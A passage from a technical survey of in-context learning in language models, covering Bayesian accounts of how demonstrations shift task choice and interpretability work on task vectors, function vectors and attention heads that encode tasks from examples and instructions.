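$$p_n = P_- + (P_+ - P_-)\,\sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{\rho_+}{\rho_-} + Kn\ln\frac{P_+}{P_-}\right)$$

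Here $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the probabilities of an example under the right task and under the competing tasks, $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$ are the priors of those tasks, and $K$ measures how efficiently the model uses each example. The curve levels off at $P_+$, which can be well below 1, whereas in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues it always levels off at 1.

Arora and colleagues compared this law with three others that have no Bayesian basis. One is a sigmoid whose log odds grow with the logarithm of $n$, more slowly than any positive power of $n$. They first trained small transformers on GINC, the synthetic dataset of Xie and colleagues. All four laws fitted the full curves almost equally well, with typical errors of 2.7 to 2.8% of the average probability. When they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law had the lowest error, 4.9%, and the next best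 had 6.2%.

On seven post-trained models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the four laws had average errors between 16 and 17%, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. If straight-line and logarithmic growth fit real models about equally well, a high correlation for $N^{1-\alpha}$ is weak evidence for that rate. Arora and colleagues say they haven't proved that language models are Bayesian learners, because other laws fit just as well.

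The fitted constants are more informative than the quality of the fit. On GINC, the fitted priors were roughly equal for the five sources, as in the training data. A sigmoid chosen only for its shape would not be expected to recover the training mixture. $K$ generally rose with the length of the examples, which is consistent with Xie and colleagues' finding that longer examples help.

### Do base models switch in the same way?

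Bigelow and colleagues tested only post-trained models, but Arora and colleagues fit their law to both the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training lowered the fitted prior of behaviours that safety training discourages, so the base model should need fewer demonstrations to switch to them. With enough demonstrations, the posterior for these behaviours approached its maximum in both versions. For most other tasks, the post-trained version gave the demonstrated answers higher probabilities.

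Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that when a prompt stated how often a coin landed on heads, base models mostly ignored the figure and gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80%. Three example flips improved their predictions markedly, although even 100 did not make them fully accurate.

Gupta and colleagues then gave the models 50 flips of a coin that favoured heads, followed by 50 of one that favoured tails. Bayesian updating described the predictions well only if older flips gradually lost influence. In the best fit for base Llama-3.1-8B, each new flip reduced the weight of all earlier ones to 88% of what it had been, compared with 47% for the post-trained version. Gemma-2-2B also discounted earlier flips faster after post-training, but Mistral-7B discounted them more slowly.

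With an 88% factor, past flips can never carry more total weight than about eight new ones, and with 47% the limit is about two. Evidence would then stop accumulating, which is a more severe slowdown than $N^{1-\alpha}$. However, these figures may exaggerate the forgetting in an ordinary few-shot prompt, because the coin did change halfway, and an ideal learner that allowed for such changes would also discount old flips.

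### When a prompt mixes several tasks

A prompt that mixes demonstrations of several tasks can also leave a model split between them, however many demonstrations it contains. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, shuffled together 20 demonstrations from each of several tasks. In one prompt, some sums had answers in digits and others in English, French or Spanish words. For the query "91 + 83", Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 52%, 13%, 11% and 22%. Qwen-1.5 72B and the post-trained GPT-3.5 also spread their probability over several tasks, though each model favoured some tasks over others. Larger Qwen-1.5 models had more of the correct answers among their most likely outputs than smaller ones did, and matched the proportions of tasks in the prompt more closely.

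The mixture rarely lasts beyond the first token of an answer. Xiong and colleagues call this "generation collapse". Bayes' rule would predict it, because a first token that belongs to a French number is strong evidence that the rest should be French too.

They see their results as support for the Bayesian account, but a posterior over single tasks should rarely be so evenly divided. Suppose a prompt has 12 demonstrations of one task and 8 of another, and each adds 2.5 bits in favour of its own task. The net evidence is 10 bits, which gives the more common task a probability of 99.9%.

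A web-text predictor could still give 60% if its training text included lists that mix tasks. Xiong and colleagues' smallest experiment rules out this explanation for one model. They trained a model with GPT-2's architecture on prompts that each contained a single task, such as picking out the second character of a string or the sixth. When they later mixed two tasks in a prompt, the model's probabilities roughly matched the tasks' proportions. The model seems to have estimated how common each task was, much as the generalising predictor estimates the share of red balls in an urn.

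### Does the model compute a posterior?

A good sigmoid fit shows how the next answer changes with the number of demonstrations. A posterior also determines how the model should respond to further evidence. For example, one head in two flips and twenty heads in forty both give an estimate of 50% heads, but another flip should change the first estimate much more than the second. Li and colleagues tested the model's response to further evidence separately.

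Li and colleagues gave nine post-trained models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the results of 64 coin flips. Some prompts listed every flip, and others gave only the number of heads and tails. The researchers then added 16 new flips and used the change in each model's estimate to calculate how many new flips the original evidence was worth. For an ideal learner, it would be worth 64 in either format. For these models, the lists were worth 20 to 53 flips and the summaries 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

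When three of the models could reason in writing first, they wrote down the counts and added the new flips. The original evidence was then worth 58 to 67 flips in either form. Li and colleagues suggest that the models estimate the evidence again from the text whenever they need it, rather than keeping a running count. A model that worked this way could still produce the switching curves of Bigelow and colleagues. The test concerned the bias of a coin, though, and the results might differ for a choice between two familiar tasks.

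Evidence from inside the network fits the Bayesian account better. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, chosen because the language models could predict them nearly optimally. After 15,000 letters, the researchers could use a linear formula to estimate the posterior over the hidden states from the residual stream, with a best $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. When they replaced the part of the activations used by the formula with values for the correct posterior, the predictions stayed about as good as before, but values for an unrelated posterior made them much worse.

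So these models compute something close to a posterior and use it to predict the next token. But that posterior is over the states of a process, after the model has seen thousands of letters from that process. To choose between tasks, a model would need a posterior over the processes themselves. Balcells and colleagues treat this as a separate level of inference and did not try to read it out.

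## Where in the network is the task represented?

To find where a model represents the task, researchers mostly copy activations from one run of the model into another and see whether the task comes with them. A prompt about capital cities makes a convenient example:

```
Japan → Tokyo
Chile → Santiago
France → Paris
Egypt →
```

The model predicts the answer from the residual stream at the last arrow. Nothing in "Egypt →" specifies that the answer should be a capital, so attention heads must bring that information from the examples. The lower layers might compress the examples into a compact representation of the task, which the upper layers then apply to Egypt. Alternatively, the upper layers might keep attending to the examples, for instance to compare Egypt with each of the other countries. If the model compresses the examples, it should be able to complete the second half of its computation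 without them.

### Activation patching

In activation patching, experimenters run a model on two prompts, copy an activation from the first run into the second, and measure how the second run's output changes. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, call the first run clean and the second corrupted. In the capitals example, the clean prompt is the one above, and a corrupted prompt could pair the same countries with the wrong cities, such as Japan with Santiago and Chile with Paris.

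Suppose the model gives "Cairo" a probability of 90% after the clean prompt and 30% after the corrupted one. The experimenters run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one attention head's output at the last arrow with its output from the clean run. The rest of the computation continues as usual. If the probability of "Cairo" rises to 40%, the head's clean output carried something useful that the corrupted prompt lacked, and the head's causal effect is 10 percentage points.

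However, the copied output might contain the answer "Cairo" rather than the task of naming capitals. Experimenters avoid this by copying from prompts that end with other countries. If an activation copied from a prompt ending in "Kenya →" makes the model answer "Cairo" for Egypt, the activation must contain some information about the relation between countries and capitals.

### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a model's computation splits into two parts. In their notation, the first part, $\mathcal{A}$, turns the demonstrations $S$ into a vector $\theta$, and the second part, $f$, applies $\theta$ to the new input $x$:

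$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

Here $T$ is the ordinary model with the whole prompt. To separate the parts, they ran the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy input, such as "Kenya →", and saved the residual stream of the last arrow after layer $L$. They then ran the model on "Egypt →" alone, replaced the arrow's residual stream after layer $L$ with the saved vector, and ran the remaining layers. The vector was the only link between the demonstrations and "Egypt", since neither run contained both.

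The experiments covered 18 tasks with one-token answers and seven base models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The best $L$ was a middle layer in every model. With that choice, the vector preserved about 80 to 90% of few-shot accuracy. Without the vector, the models reached 10 to 20%. The table gives the percentage of correct capitals for four of the models.

| Model | No examples | Task vector | Examples in the prompt |
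|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 19 | 72 | 80 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 21 | 76 | 82 |
| LLaMA 7B | 28 | 82 | 80 |
| LLaMA 13B | 17 | 84 | 86 |

Some tasks transferred much less well. Pythia 2.8B translated 76% of English words into Spanish with examples in the prompt, but only 26% with the vector.

These results show that a vector can replace the examples, but an intact model might still rely on the examples. Hendel and colleagues therefore left the examples in place and inserted a vector from a different task. When the examples showed verbs changed to the past tense and the vector came from a prompt for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, it performed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. So the upper layers mostly used the vector even when they could attend to examples that conflicted with it.

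### Function vectors

A task vector contains everything in the arrow's residual stream at one layer, including information that has nothing to do with the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that deliver the task, again in base models. Their procedure has six steps:

1. For each task, take few-shot prompts that the model answers correctly and average each head's output at the last token.
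2. Make corrupted prompts by shuffling the labels, so that each country appears with a random capital.
3. Run a corrupted prompt, replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Repeat this for every head, average the gains over prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the largest gains.
5. For a given task, add up the average outputs of these heads. The sum is the function vector.
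6. Add the function vector to the last token's residual stream in a prompt with no examples, about a third of the way up the network.

If $\bar{a}^t$ is a head's average output on task $t$, $\tilde{p}$ is a shuffled prompt and $y$ is the right answer, then the gain in the third step and the vector in the fifth are

$$\text{gain}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y], \qquad v_t = \sum_{a \in \text{top heads}} \bar{a}^t$$

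where $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's probability for $y$. Todd and colleagues kept 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only inputs that the model answered correctly with ten proper examples.

| Model and intervention | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J, average residual stream added | 79.5% | 9.5% |
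| GPT-J, function vector added | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, function vector added | 96.5% | 83.8% |

Shuffled examples still show the format and the kind of answer, which probably explains why the vector worked better with them. Results also varied by task. When the prompt had no examples, GPT-J with the vector gave the correct capital 83.2% of the time but the correct past tense only 19.7% of the time.

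The vector also changes how the model continues ordinary prose. GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but with the capitals vector added, it continued with Amsterdam. The same vector works for every country, so each capital's name must come from the rest of the network. Adding the vector in the late layers had much less effect, presumably because too few layers remained to look up the answer.

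Making all capitals more likely accounts for much of the vector's effect on naming capitals, but promoting likely answers explains much less of the effect on four other tasks. When Todd and colleagues converted the capitals vector directly into token probabilities, Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid were the most likely. They then constructed another vector that gave the same probabilities for the top 100 tokens. With it, the model named 58.1% of capitals correctly. Vectors constructed in the same way for antonyms, capitalisation, French translation and the past tense all scored below 6%, far less than the originals.

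Some function vectors can be combined by adding and subtracting them. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J lists of countries and asked for the capital of the last one. They added the vector for copying the last item to the vector for naming the first item's capital, then subtracted the vector for copying the first item. The combined vector gave 60% accuracy, compared with 32% for ten examples in the prompt. The same method gave only 7% for antonyms, compared with 25% for examples in the prompt.

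### The layer after which the examples can go

One-token answers are a limited test, because a model writing a whole sentence might need to attend to the examples again at each word. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, tested models on translating full sentences and writing short programs. They blocked attention to the examples from a chosen layer upwards. If the block starts at layer 16, the earlier layers can still use the examples, but layer 16 and those above it can attend only to the sentence being translated and the output so far.

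With five examples, Llama-3.1-8B needed access to them up to about layer 16 of 32 to translate from English into French, and up to about layer 13 to translate from French into English. BLOOM-3B needed access until layers 15 to 20 of 30, and GPT-Neo-2.7B until about layer 25 of 32. Beyond these points, which Sia and colleagues call task recognition points, access to the examples improved the translations little or not at all. When they blocked access from the lowest layers onwards, the score fell to nearly zero. As they moved the start of the block up through the middle layers, the score rose steeply, and these few layers accounted for over 80% of the best score.

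The base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B reached the plateau at about the same layer. The code model StarCoder2 also had a clear recognition point, around layer 19 in the 3-billion-parameter version and layers 20 to 23 in the 7-billion-parameter version. Llama 2, which was poor at programming, improved only gradually as the block moved up. A sharp recognition point may therefore appear only when the model already does the task well.

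This method shows that the upper layers can finish a long answer without attending to the examples, so they don't need to compare the new sentence with each one. It doesn't show that the task fits into a single vector. Blocking attention to the examples leaves the residual streams of all the words in the new sentence untouched, and the task information could be spread over many of them.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

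Before 2023, the main candidate mechanism for in-context learning was the induction head, which copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, even in large models. But an induction head alone can't produce "Cairo", because the word doesn't appear in the prompt.

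Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 base models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score, based on its attention to repeated random tokens, and a function-vector score, based on the procedure of Todd and colleagues. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. In the other five, the two top groups overlapped by 5 to 15%. The scores were still correlated, and the top heads on one score typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other.

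Yin and Steinhardt tested which heads matter for few-shot accuracy by ablating them, which meant replacing their outputs with averages over many tasks. Ablating function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than ablating induction heads, especially in the larger models. Some heads scored highly on both measures, so the researchers also ablated each type while sparing the top heads of the other. In models with over a billion parameters, ablating induction heads this way lowered accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads this way still lowered accuracy considerably.

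Yin and Steinhardt chose the function-vector heads using 26 tasks and measured the damage on 19 others, so these heads evidently matter for tasks that weren't used to select them. Using the same tasks for both steps might have made the comparison unfair, because the definition of a function-vector head depends on its effect on few-shot answers.

Earlier studies reached a different conclusion partly because they measured how much a longer context helps prediction in general, by taking the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token of a text and its loss on the 500th. In all but the smallest models, ablating induction heads affected this difference more than ablating function-vector heads did. Model size also matters, as the two kinds of head were about equally important for few-shot accuracy in the 70-million-parameter model.

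In Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy started to improve with the induction heads, so they probably contributed early on. Many heads that became function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction heads help function-vector heads develop, but they haven't tested what happens if a model can't form induction heads during training.

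### Recognition heads and learning heads

Pan and colleagues had separated task recognition from task learning by changing the labels in prompts. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the attention heads responsible for each. Their method relies on the model's last step, which compares the final residual stream with a fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token becomes more probable as the residual stream moves further in the direction of its vector.

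For film reviews, the vectors for "positive" and "negative" define a plane. A head that pushes the residual stream into this plane makes the model more likely to answer with one of the two labels. A head that pushes it towards "positive" and away from "negative" helps to choose between them. If $a$ is a head's output, $P$ is the projection onto the plane (or, with more labels, the corresponding subspace), $w_y$ is the vector for label $y$ and $y^*$ is the correct label, the two scores are

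$$\text{recognition} = \lVert P a \rVert, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\text{mean}_{y \ne y^*}\; a \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_y)}{\lVert P a \rVert}$$

On seven classification datasets, the two rankings shared few top heads. Learning heads attended more to the new input, which they would need to choose its label. Induction heads resembled recognition heads much more than they resembled learning heads. In Llama-3-8B, for example, the top 10% of induction heads corresponded to roughly the top 20% of recognition heads but only the top 50% of learning heads.

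Yang, Cho and Inoue present this as support for Yin and Steinhardt, who had nevertheless found that induction heads matter little for few-shot accuracy unless they are also function-vector heads. The choice of tasks may explain part of the difference. In classification, the right label usually appears in the prompt, so copying earlier labels narrows down the answer, but copying can't supply the capital of a country that isn't in the examples. The scores also measure only how a head's output points directly towards the label tokens. Function-vector heads seem to deliver the task in a form that later layers have to process, so they could score low on both scores.

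### How the demonstrations add up

Function vectors are averages over many prompts, which hides what each demonstration contributes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, therefore computed a separate vector for every prompt. They then blocked attention so that the last token could attend only to the new input and one of the $n$ demonstrations, and computed the vector again. This gave one vector $v_i$ for each demonstration, and they fitted the full vector as a weighted sum:

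$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The weights depended on a demonstration's position in the prompt but were the same for every prompt in a batch. In Gemma-2-2B, with 3, 5 or 10 demonstrations, the mean cosine similarity between the weighted sum and the full vector was at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction. The mean $R^2$, the share of the full vector's variation that the sum accounted for, was at least 0.875. Adding the sum to prompts without demonstrations also recovered most of the accuracy that the full vector gave.

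In the Bayesian account, each demonstration adds evidence to the log odds, and a network could do this by adding vectors. But such a network need not add the same amount each time. The attention weights in a head always sum to 1, so each new demonstration takes some attention away from other tokens, often including earlier demonstrations. This may be one reason evidence in real models grows more slowly than the number of demonstrations. Wang and colleagues suggest that later demonstrations also add less because they largely repeat what is already in the vector.

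An ideal Bayesian predictor would also learn more from some demonstrations than from others. If the task is to put verbs into the past tense, the pair "cut → cut" could also be an example of copying, but "go → went" could not. Wang and colleagues built prompts with about two ambiguous demonstrations for each unambiguous one. In a past-tense task with ten demonstrations, three of them unambiguous, an even split would give the unambiguous ones 30% of the attention. They received 61% in the intact model but only 32% when the researchers blocked attention between demonstrations. Across the ambiguous tasks, the heads generally favoured unambiguous demonstrations even with that attention blocked, so exchanging information between demonstrations strengthens the preference but is not required for it.

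Each attention head computes a key and a value from every earlier token. The keys determine how much attention each token receives, and the values are what the head copies. Wang and colleagues combined the attention pattern from the intact model with the values from the version with blocked attention, and vice versa. The improvement in the function vector came mainly from the attention pattern. Changes to the values sometimes improved it and sometimes made it worse.

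In most of the ambiguous tasks, replacing the demonstrations changed which ones the heads attended to most. Replacing the new input mainly changed the total attention to the demonstrations. Many theoretical models of in-context learning assume instead that attention goes to the demonstrations whose inputs most resemble the new one. The main exception was capitalisation tasks, where the new input had more influence on which demonstrations received attention.

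### Can one vector carry every task?

Most of the tasks discussed so far require applying one simple rule. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a single vector is too limited for other tasks. They propose that an injected task vector acts as one artificial demonstration, a weighted combination of the real ones.

The argument starts from a simplified transformer that learns a linear map from its demonstrations. If the only demonstration has input $x_1$ and output $y_1$, the map it learns is proportional to $W = y_1 x_1^\top$. This matrix has rank one, so it sends every input to a multiple of $y_1$. Suppose the task runs both ways, so that $W$ must turn $x$ into $y$ and $y$ into $x$. Both outputs are multiples of the same vector, so $y = \lambda x$ for some number $\lambda$. Then $x = Wy = \lambda Wx = \lambda y = \lambda^2 x$,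 so $\lambda$ must be 1 or −1. The only two-way tasks a rank-one map can perform are therefore copying its input and reversing its sign.

Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama-7B with ten demonstrations. In a two-way prompt, "a" might become "A" while "B" becomes "b". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | One way, examples | One way, vector | Both ways, examples | Both ways, vector |
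|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 100 | 91 | 100 | 55 |
| English to French | 83 | 84 | 54 | 35 |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 99 | 95 | 80 | 41 |
| Singular to plural | 88 | 78 | 76 | 51 |

With letters, the vector usually produced the right letter but not reliably in the right case. The two exceptions that the theory allows also appeared, with the vector scoring 98% on copying and 73% on antonyms. One can think of taking an antonym as a change of sign.

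A single extracted vector clearly fails on two-way tasks, but the explanation is less certain. The proof concerns a linear model, whereas the Llama layers that process a task vector are nonlinear. On tasks such as plurals and verb forms, a vector from ten demonstrations also gave Llama-13B 85% accuracy, compared with 56% for one real demonstration, so if the vector acts as a single demonstration, it must be an unusually good one. A simpler possibility is that the model has already selected upper case by the time it reaches the arrow after "a", so the saved vector contains only half of the task. Replacing every arrow in a four-example prompt with its own vector raised Llama-13B's accuracy on two-way tasks from 67.2% to 72.5%, slightly above the 70.4% for replacing only the last one.

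Some of the weakness of extracted vectors comes from how researchers obtain them. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) instead trained a vector by gradient descent to make the correct answers more probable, without changing the model's weights. Averaged over seven tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, the trained vectors beat both kinds of extracted vector at every layer. When added in early layers, they matched or exceeded the accuracy of prompting with eight demonstrations. On film reviews, a single trained vector gave 92.9% accuracy. Trained vectors also worked at positions other than the last token and still had some effect in late layers, where extracted vectors fail.

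So a single vector can do more than the extracted ones do. But a vector can be trained on many more labelled examples than a prompt contains, so its success doesn't show that the model forms an equally good one while reading eight demonstrations. Trained vectors still help explain what happens after injection. Yang and colleagues found that later attention heads are mainly responsible for turning the vector into an answer, and that the process is largely linear. The layers rotate a vector added early towards the tokens relevant to the task, but mostly lengthen one added late.

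Longer reasoning is harder to replace with a fixed vector. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start from an exact description of what demonstrations do to an attention head. Let $w$ be the share of the head's attention that goes to tokens outside the demonstrations, and let $u'$ be what the head would output if it could attend only to those tokens. Its actual output is

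$$u = w\,u' + b$$

where $b$ is the part it takes from the demonstrations. If a head gives 40% of its attention to the demonstrations, then $w = 0.6$, and the head passes on what it reads from the new input at only 60% strength. A function vector supplies something like $b$ but ignores this scaling, so it adds the same thing whatever the input is.

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues average $w$ and $b$ over several inputs and apply the averages to prompts without examples, at every layer and position. They call the result a task operator. On four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, earlier methods recovered much of the benefit of examples in simple tasks such as changing text to upper case, but did poorly when the answer required several steps of reasoning. Across eight tasks, including school mathematics problems, the operator did best overall. It added little on tasks where examples barely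 improved accuracy or lowered it.

The few places in the network that mattered most for the operator differed from task to task, so a method that always takes its vector from the same place will miss some of them. The operator is also much larger than a single vector. Its success is therefore evidence that the model has a reusable internal state for the task, but not that it compresses every task into one point in one layer.

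### Task and format

Function vectors tolerate moderate changes in prompt layout. When Todd and colleagues varied the labels and separators around inputs and outputs in 20 ways, the vectors raised GPT-J's average accuracy on prompts without examples from 6.2% to 40.0%. Function vectors tolerate larger changes less well. Opiełka and colleagues extracted them for the same relation, such as antonyms, from English word pairs, French word pairs and multiple-choice questions. The vectors from word pairs were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice questions, meaning their directions were almost unrelated.

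Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation whatever the format. They summed the outputs of the best ones to form a "concept vector". In Llama 3.1 70B, the top 20 of these heads did not overlap with the top 20 function-vector heads. To compare the two kinds of vector, they used prompts that mixed antonyms with translations into French. After "salty →", the model gave 49% probability to the beginning of the French word for salty and 2% to "sweet". The table lists the tokens that gained most from each antonym vector, with the gain in percentage points.

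| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French word pairs | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27), which begin French words for sweet | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple-choice questions | An opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The concept vectors were more consistent, but they had smaller effects overall and did almost nothing in prompts without examples. The function vectors carried the language and layout of the answer along with the relation. Next-token prediction requires all three, because the antonym relation alone doesn't determine whether the answer begins with "sweet", a French word or a bracket. An instruction changes the prompt's format even more than a multiple-choice question does, yet Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in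 language models?*, extracted function vectors from instructions as well.

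## Do instructions and examples produce the same internal state?

The prompt "Map a country to its capital city: Q: Egypt A:" should lead to "Cairo", as the list of countries and capitals did in the previous section. In the Bayesian account, both prompts are evidence for the same task, but a network could still reach the same answer through a different internal state for each prompt.

Instructions and examples also require different inferences, which *An Incomplete Loop* (2024) illustrates with linear functions. If the instruction is to apply $y = 5x + 3$ to −3, the model only has to do the arithmetic to get −12. If the prompt instead shows 1 becoming 8 and 2 becoming 13, the model first has to work out the same function from the examples. Ten independent demonstrations also provide ten pieces of evidence, whereas *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* treats one instruction copied to several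 places as a single piece.

Davidson and colleagues extracted function vectors from instruction prompts and from example prompts to compare the resulting internal states. They used five base models and seven post-trained versions of them, all with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

### Extracting a function vector from an instruction

Davidson and colleagues used 50 datasets, with tasks such as naming antonyms, capitals and Spanish translations. For each dataset, they had Llama-3.1-405B infer the task from demonstrations and write instructions for it, some up to 16 tokens long and others longer. They kept the five instructions that worked best for each model, then built the function vectors the same way as for demonstrations, using the 20 heads with the largest causal effects.

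Measuring a head's causal effect requires a prompt without the task information. Shuffling the labels removes that information from examples, but an instruction has no labels. Deleting the instruction would shorten the prompt, so the measurement would mix the effect of the task information with the effect of having any text there. Davidson and colleagues therefore replaced each instruction with uninformative text of about the same length and probability under the model. The table shows the three kinds of text they used, with examples for the antonym instruction "Create an opposing term".

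| Replacement text | Example |
|---|---|
| Random tokens, each about as probable as the one it replaces | "cabbage(path_info ===" |
| A passage from Wikipedia | "The adult cattle egret" |
| An instruction for another task | "Provide the plural version" |

Comparing with an instruction for another task isolates information about which task to do, because both prompts show that there is a task. Random tokens and Wikipedia passages don't show this. The top heads differed little between the three comparisons, so Davidson and colleagues averaged the results.

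### What the vectors do

In the best models, adding an instruction's function vector to prompts with no instruction or examples raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. The vectors worked much better in post-trained models than in base models, and they worked especially poorly in the Llama-3.1-8B base model. The choice of layer may partly explain that model's poor result. Davidson and colleagues added every vector a third of the way up the network, which is layer 11 in this model, but its instruction vectors worked best at layer 15. Using the best layer for each model raised accuracy but did not change the overall pattern, so the choice of layer does not explain the whole gap between post-trained and base models.

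Adding both the instruction vector and the demonstration vector gave higher accuracy than adding either alone, except in the 8B base model. This suggests that the two vectors carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain came from the larger intervention.

### Mostly different heads

The 20 heads with the largest effects for demonstrations and the 20 for instructions had 7 heads in common in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. These counts were the same for the base and post-trained versions. The overlap is well above chance, since two random sets of 20 heads would share fewer than one on average, but most of the top heads matter mainly for one kind of prompt.

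The next table gives the average effect of these heads in Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points of probability for the right answer.

| Heads selected using | Effect measured on | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Demonstrations | 1.36 | 1.47 |
| Demonstrations | Instructions | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Instructions | Instructions | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Instructions | Demonstrations | 0.31 | 0.37 |

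In the base model, the heads selected using demonstrations lose over 90% of their effect when the task comes from an instruction. The heads selected using instructions have about the same small effect with either kind of prompt. Davidson and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they built vectors from one set of heads and the activations from the other kind of prompt. Accuracy always fell, but it usually fell less when they took the instruction heads' activations from demonstrations than when they took the demonstration heads' activations from instructions. They infer that models process instructions partly with heads that play a minor role in learning from demonstrations.

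Even the best instruction heads have small effects, which suggests that the model uses many heads to process an instruction. Post-training more than doubled the average effect of these instruction heads in Llama-3.1-8B but hardly changed that of the demonstration heads. In OLMo 2 7B, however, demonstration heads had 2.1 times the effect of instruction heads before post-training and 2.7 times afterwards.

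Low overlap between two sets of heads is weak evidence for two mechanisms, because a model may be able to do the same task with different sets of heads. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, and adjusted the gates to make the correct text as probable as possible. They fitted the gates ten times for each task. In the Llama-3.1-8B base model, 68.5% of heads were classified as helpful for syntax tasks in at least one fit, but only 1.4% were in all ten.

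However, Nam and colleagues also found gates that suppressed either instruction following or learning from examples without disrupting the other. This is stronger evidence that the two abilities are separate than a comparison of rankings, because it shows that one can fail while the other still works.

### Heads that name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for a different kind of head and found much more in common between instructions and examples. They converted each head's output directly into token probabilities and kept the heads whose ten most likely tokens included a word describing the task in at least 10% of prompts. In the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, one head in layer 16 favoured "cities" both after "The capital city of Japan is" and after "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". The second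 prompt contains no word for "city", so the model must have inferred the category from the examples. When the task was to name a product's maker, the same head favoured "companies".

Across 17 tasks, instructions and demonstrations shared an average of 73% of these heads. The heads' outputs were also largely interchangeable. Yang and colleagues averaged the outputs over either instruction prompts or demonstration prompts, scaled them up and copied them into prompts as short as "Japan:". Accuracy rose by similar amounts with either source, but outputs from a related task, such as naming currencies, did not have this effect. The heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. Base models also had such heads, usually fewer than their post-trained versions, but the causal effects were comparable.

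This result is compatible with the split that Davidson and colleagues found, because the heads that name the task are largely distinct from the function-vector heads. Selecting heads by the words they favour finds the meaning that the two prompts share, while selecting them by their effect on the answer can also find heads that carry the layout. Opiełka and colleagues found a similar division between function-vector and concept-vector heads. Even when they copied activations between word pairs and multiple-choice questions, the function-vector heads had the largest effects.

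The shared heads may also help explain why some prompts work better than others. In most of the tasks, adding demonstrations activated more of these heads or strengthened their output, and accuracy rose too. Misleading demonstrations had the opposite effect. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge", because North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country. Prompts with this pair weakened the heads for makers and strengthened those for countries. Yang and colleagues also corrected some failed prompts by strengthening the right heads.

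### Do base models need post-training to follow instructions?

Davidson and colleagues suggest that learning from demonstrations is more basic to language models than following instructions, which requires post-training. Their accuracy figures for prompts without added vectors support only a weaker claim. The table shows average accuracy across all tasks, in percent.

| Model | No instruction or examples | Ten demonstrations | Best instruction |
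|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 12.8 | 74.0 | 65.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, post-trained | 6.9 | 80.4 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 12.8 | 82.1 | 82.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 7.7 | 84.6 | 88.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 16.9 | 72.9 | 85.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B, post-trained | 14.7 | 77.4 | 87.0 |

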